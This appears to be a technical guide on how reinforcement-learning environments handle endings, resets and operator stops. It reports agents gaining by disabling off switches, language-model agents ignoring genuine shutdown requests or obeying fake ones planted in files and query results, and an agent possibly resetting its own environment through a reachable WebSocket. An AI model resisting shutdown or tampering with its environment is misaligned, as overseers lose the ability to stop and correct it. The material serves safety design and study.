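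Whether the principle holds in practice depends on how operators deploy the software. Even in production mode, the server keeps a WebSocket (a two-way network connection) that accepts reset messages. The guide warns operators to keep agents away from this connection, but Hugging Face's *Core API* lists it among the "safe endpoints", and the diagram in Hugging Face's *Concepts* labels the program that calls `reset` as "Your Agent". An agent that can reach the connection from its sandbox might be able to reset its own environment, even if it has no tool for doing so.

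OpenEnv also returns a single "done" signal, as Gym did before version 0.26, so a designer has to put the reason for an ending in the accompanying metadata. A careful designer would want OpenEnv's stricter rules for resets and Gymnasium's stricter rules for endings.

### Three acceptance tests

Adding a constant $k$ to every reward shows how close a task is to rewarding the wrong behaviour. With quitting and time-outs scored as failures, the example returns become $-3 + 10k$ for trying, −20 for quitting and $-30 + 100k$ for pausing. Trying is best when $k$ is between −1.7 and 0.3. With the original scores of zero, no constant made trying best. A designer who finds a narrow range should be wary of anything that shifts the rewards.

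A variation of this test checks the learning code. In a discounted task, the designer adds $k$ to every reward and a further $\gamma k/(1-\gamma)$ to the last reward before each termination, to replace the $k$ per step that the agent would have received in the absorbing state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 0.01$, the extra amount is 0.99. Truncations get no extra amount, because bootstrapping already supplies it. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the agent should behave as before. If it doesn't, the code is probably mishandling endings, though a large $k$ could also make learning unstable.

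The EarlyTerm pair from Freire and colleagues tests for a built-in preference for long or short episodes. The agent should stay if each step earns +1 and leave if each step earns −1. The test is most useful when run on the complete training code, including any steps that rescale rewards or discard runs, because those steps can introduce the bias. It also needs several random seeds, since some learners get the right answer by luck.

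To check whether a reset leaves anything behind from the previous episode, the designer can save the environment's state after one reset, run an episode that changes as much as possible, reset with the same seed, and compare the two states. The comparison should cover running programs, databases and caches as well as files. The designer can also write a unique marker everywhere the agent can write and search for it after the reset, which may catch leftovers that nobody thought to check for.

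If the designer can't inspect part of the state, such as the state of an external website, they can compare behaviour instead, by running the same agent, with learning switched off, in new environments and in ones that have already hosted many episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, the designer needs about 350 episodes in each group. Neither comparing behaviour nor comparing states will reveal an answer that is present in every starting state, such as a fix in a project's Git history.

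### What the rules cost

Scoring every unsuccessful ending as a failure discourages honest giving up. If quitting has a payoff of $-q$ and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, trying is worth $30p - 21$ in the example task. The agent should try when

$$p > \frac{21 - q}{30}$$

| Payoff for quitting | Success rate needed to make trying worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| −6 | 50% |
| −15 | 20% |
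| −20 | 3.3% |

With a payoff of −20, the agent would take on a task that it fails 19 times out of 20, which is a bad policy if the failures do real harm. A language-model agent in the same position gains nothing by admitting that it can't solve a problem, since a wrong guess scores no worse than the admission and the guess might be right.

A payoff of −6 for quitting is a reasonable compromise if the designer wants the agent to try whenever it has at least an even chance. But the payoff should depend on the state the agent leaves behind. Suppose the agent can quit at any time for −6 and sees after nine steps that it will fail. Quitting gives −6.9 and carrying on gives −21, so it will quit. That is good behaviour if quitting prevents the harm. If the harm has already happened, quitting should score the same as failing.

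If a full reset takes three minutes and an episode lasts two, resets take up 60% of training time. Doing a full reset only after every tenth episode, and a ten-second partial reset after the others, cuts this to about 18%, but anything the partial reset misses can then affect up to nine later episodes.

In a team, one agent may die long before the task ends, which makes its payoff hard to choose. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent whose self-sacrifice helps its team win later. If the agent's return stops at its death, it gets no credit for the win. The usual remedy is to keep the dead agent in an absorbing state with nonzero rewards, where it continues to share the team's rewards until everyone finishes.

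Keeping placeholders for inactive agents uses memory and computing time. Cohen and colleagues also found that it can slow learning. They trained a small network to average up to ten numbers, and it needed more examples when more of its inputs were placeholders. Their method, MA-POCA, processes only the active agents but still passes later team rewards back to those that have gone. It clearly outperformed the standard placeholder design on tasks where agents appear or disappear partway through.

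### When an operator stops the agent

An operator may need to stop an agent for maintenance or in an emergency. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that if the training code records the stop as a termination worth zero, the agent can gain by either preventing or causing it, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero. In the example task, five steps into an attempt, the expected future reward is −2.5 for an agent with a 60% success rate and 6.5 for one with a 90% success rate, so the weaker agent gains by causing a stop and the stronger one by avoiding it.

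Leike and colleagues built a small test of whether an agent will disable its own off switch. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, in an episode of at most 100 steps. The direct route crosses a cell that, with probability 0.5, traps the agent for the rest of the episode, which represents an operator switching it off. The agent can disable this mechanism by taking a detour to press a button. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour adds 5, the direct route is worth about 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 = −30, and the detour is worth 50 − 15 = 35. The reward therefore favours pressing the button, which the designers don't want.

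Shutdowns can also affect an agent less dramatically than by leading it to disable the switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. This reduces the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the designer still thinks carrying matters more.

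Their solution is to treat a stop as a temporary change to the agent's policy and not as an event in the environment. If $I(h)$ is the chance that the agent should be stopped after history $h$, and $\theta$ is the chance that the stop takes effect, the agent chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\theta I(h)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid h) + \left(1 - \theta I(h)\right)\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is the policy the operator imposes, such as standing still. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

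They prove that Q-learning has this property in finite tasks where the agent can get from any state to any other. Its target uses the best next action in its table, so it doesn't matter if the operator forces a different one. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that came next, so the operator's interventions affect its estimates unless the designer modifies the algorithm. The proof also requires $\theta$ to start below 1 and rise slowly. Early in training, some stops therefore fail, which lets the agent explore everything but is a problem if the stops are meant to prevent accidents.

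The guarantee no longer holds if the code marks the stop as a termination, because even Q-learning then assigns a value of zero to everything after the stop. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the interrupted runs instead is likely to introduce another bias. It would also let an agent that could provoke a stop get its failures discarded.

A designer can instead mark the stop as a truncation and bootstrap, as Pronovost and colleagues did with their lunar lander. In the example, the learner would add its estimate of −2.5 for the rest of the weaker agent's attempt, so the agent would gain nothing from being stopped. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimate is. If the estimate were −1, being stopped would look 1.5 better than carrying on.

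*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving the agent into a simulation after a stop, where it keeps collecting reward as though nothing had happened. This avoids relying on a value estimate, but it requires a simulation good enough to replace the real task and works by deceiving the agent.

Another approach trains agents to be neutral about how long an episode lasts. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues on a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories). The reward encourages an agent to make every possible episode length equally likely and to perform well at whichever length occurs. Agents in small grid worlds learned to do both nearly optimally. The method would need care in a task where episode length depends on the agent's effort as well as on the operator. In the example task, quitting, trying and pausing lead to episodes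 of three different lengths, so a perfectly neutral agent would try only a third of the time.

Language-model agents may receive an instruction to stop as a message, which they can ignore. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of unfinished work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in recorded sessions with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest individual rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

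Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. One of them, Kimi K3, responded to a warning about its token budget by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These explanations are consistent with an incentive to complete the task, but the tests don't show that training rewards caused the behaviour. About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

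Making agents more willing to stop isn't enough. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32, while Qwen stopped for none. Without the check, Qwen also failed to comply with 47.5% of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 4.0% for Gemini. An operator who can end the process from outside, as a training loop does, doesn't have to rely on the agent to judge which requests are genuine or to comply with them.
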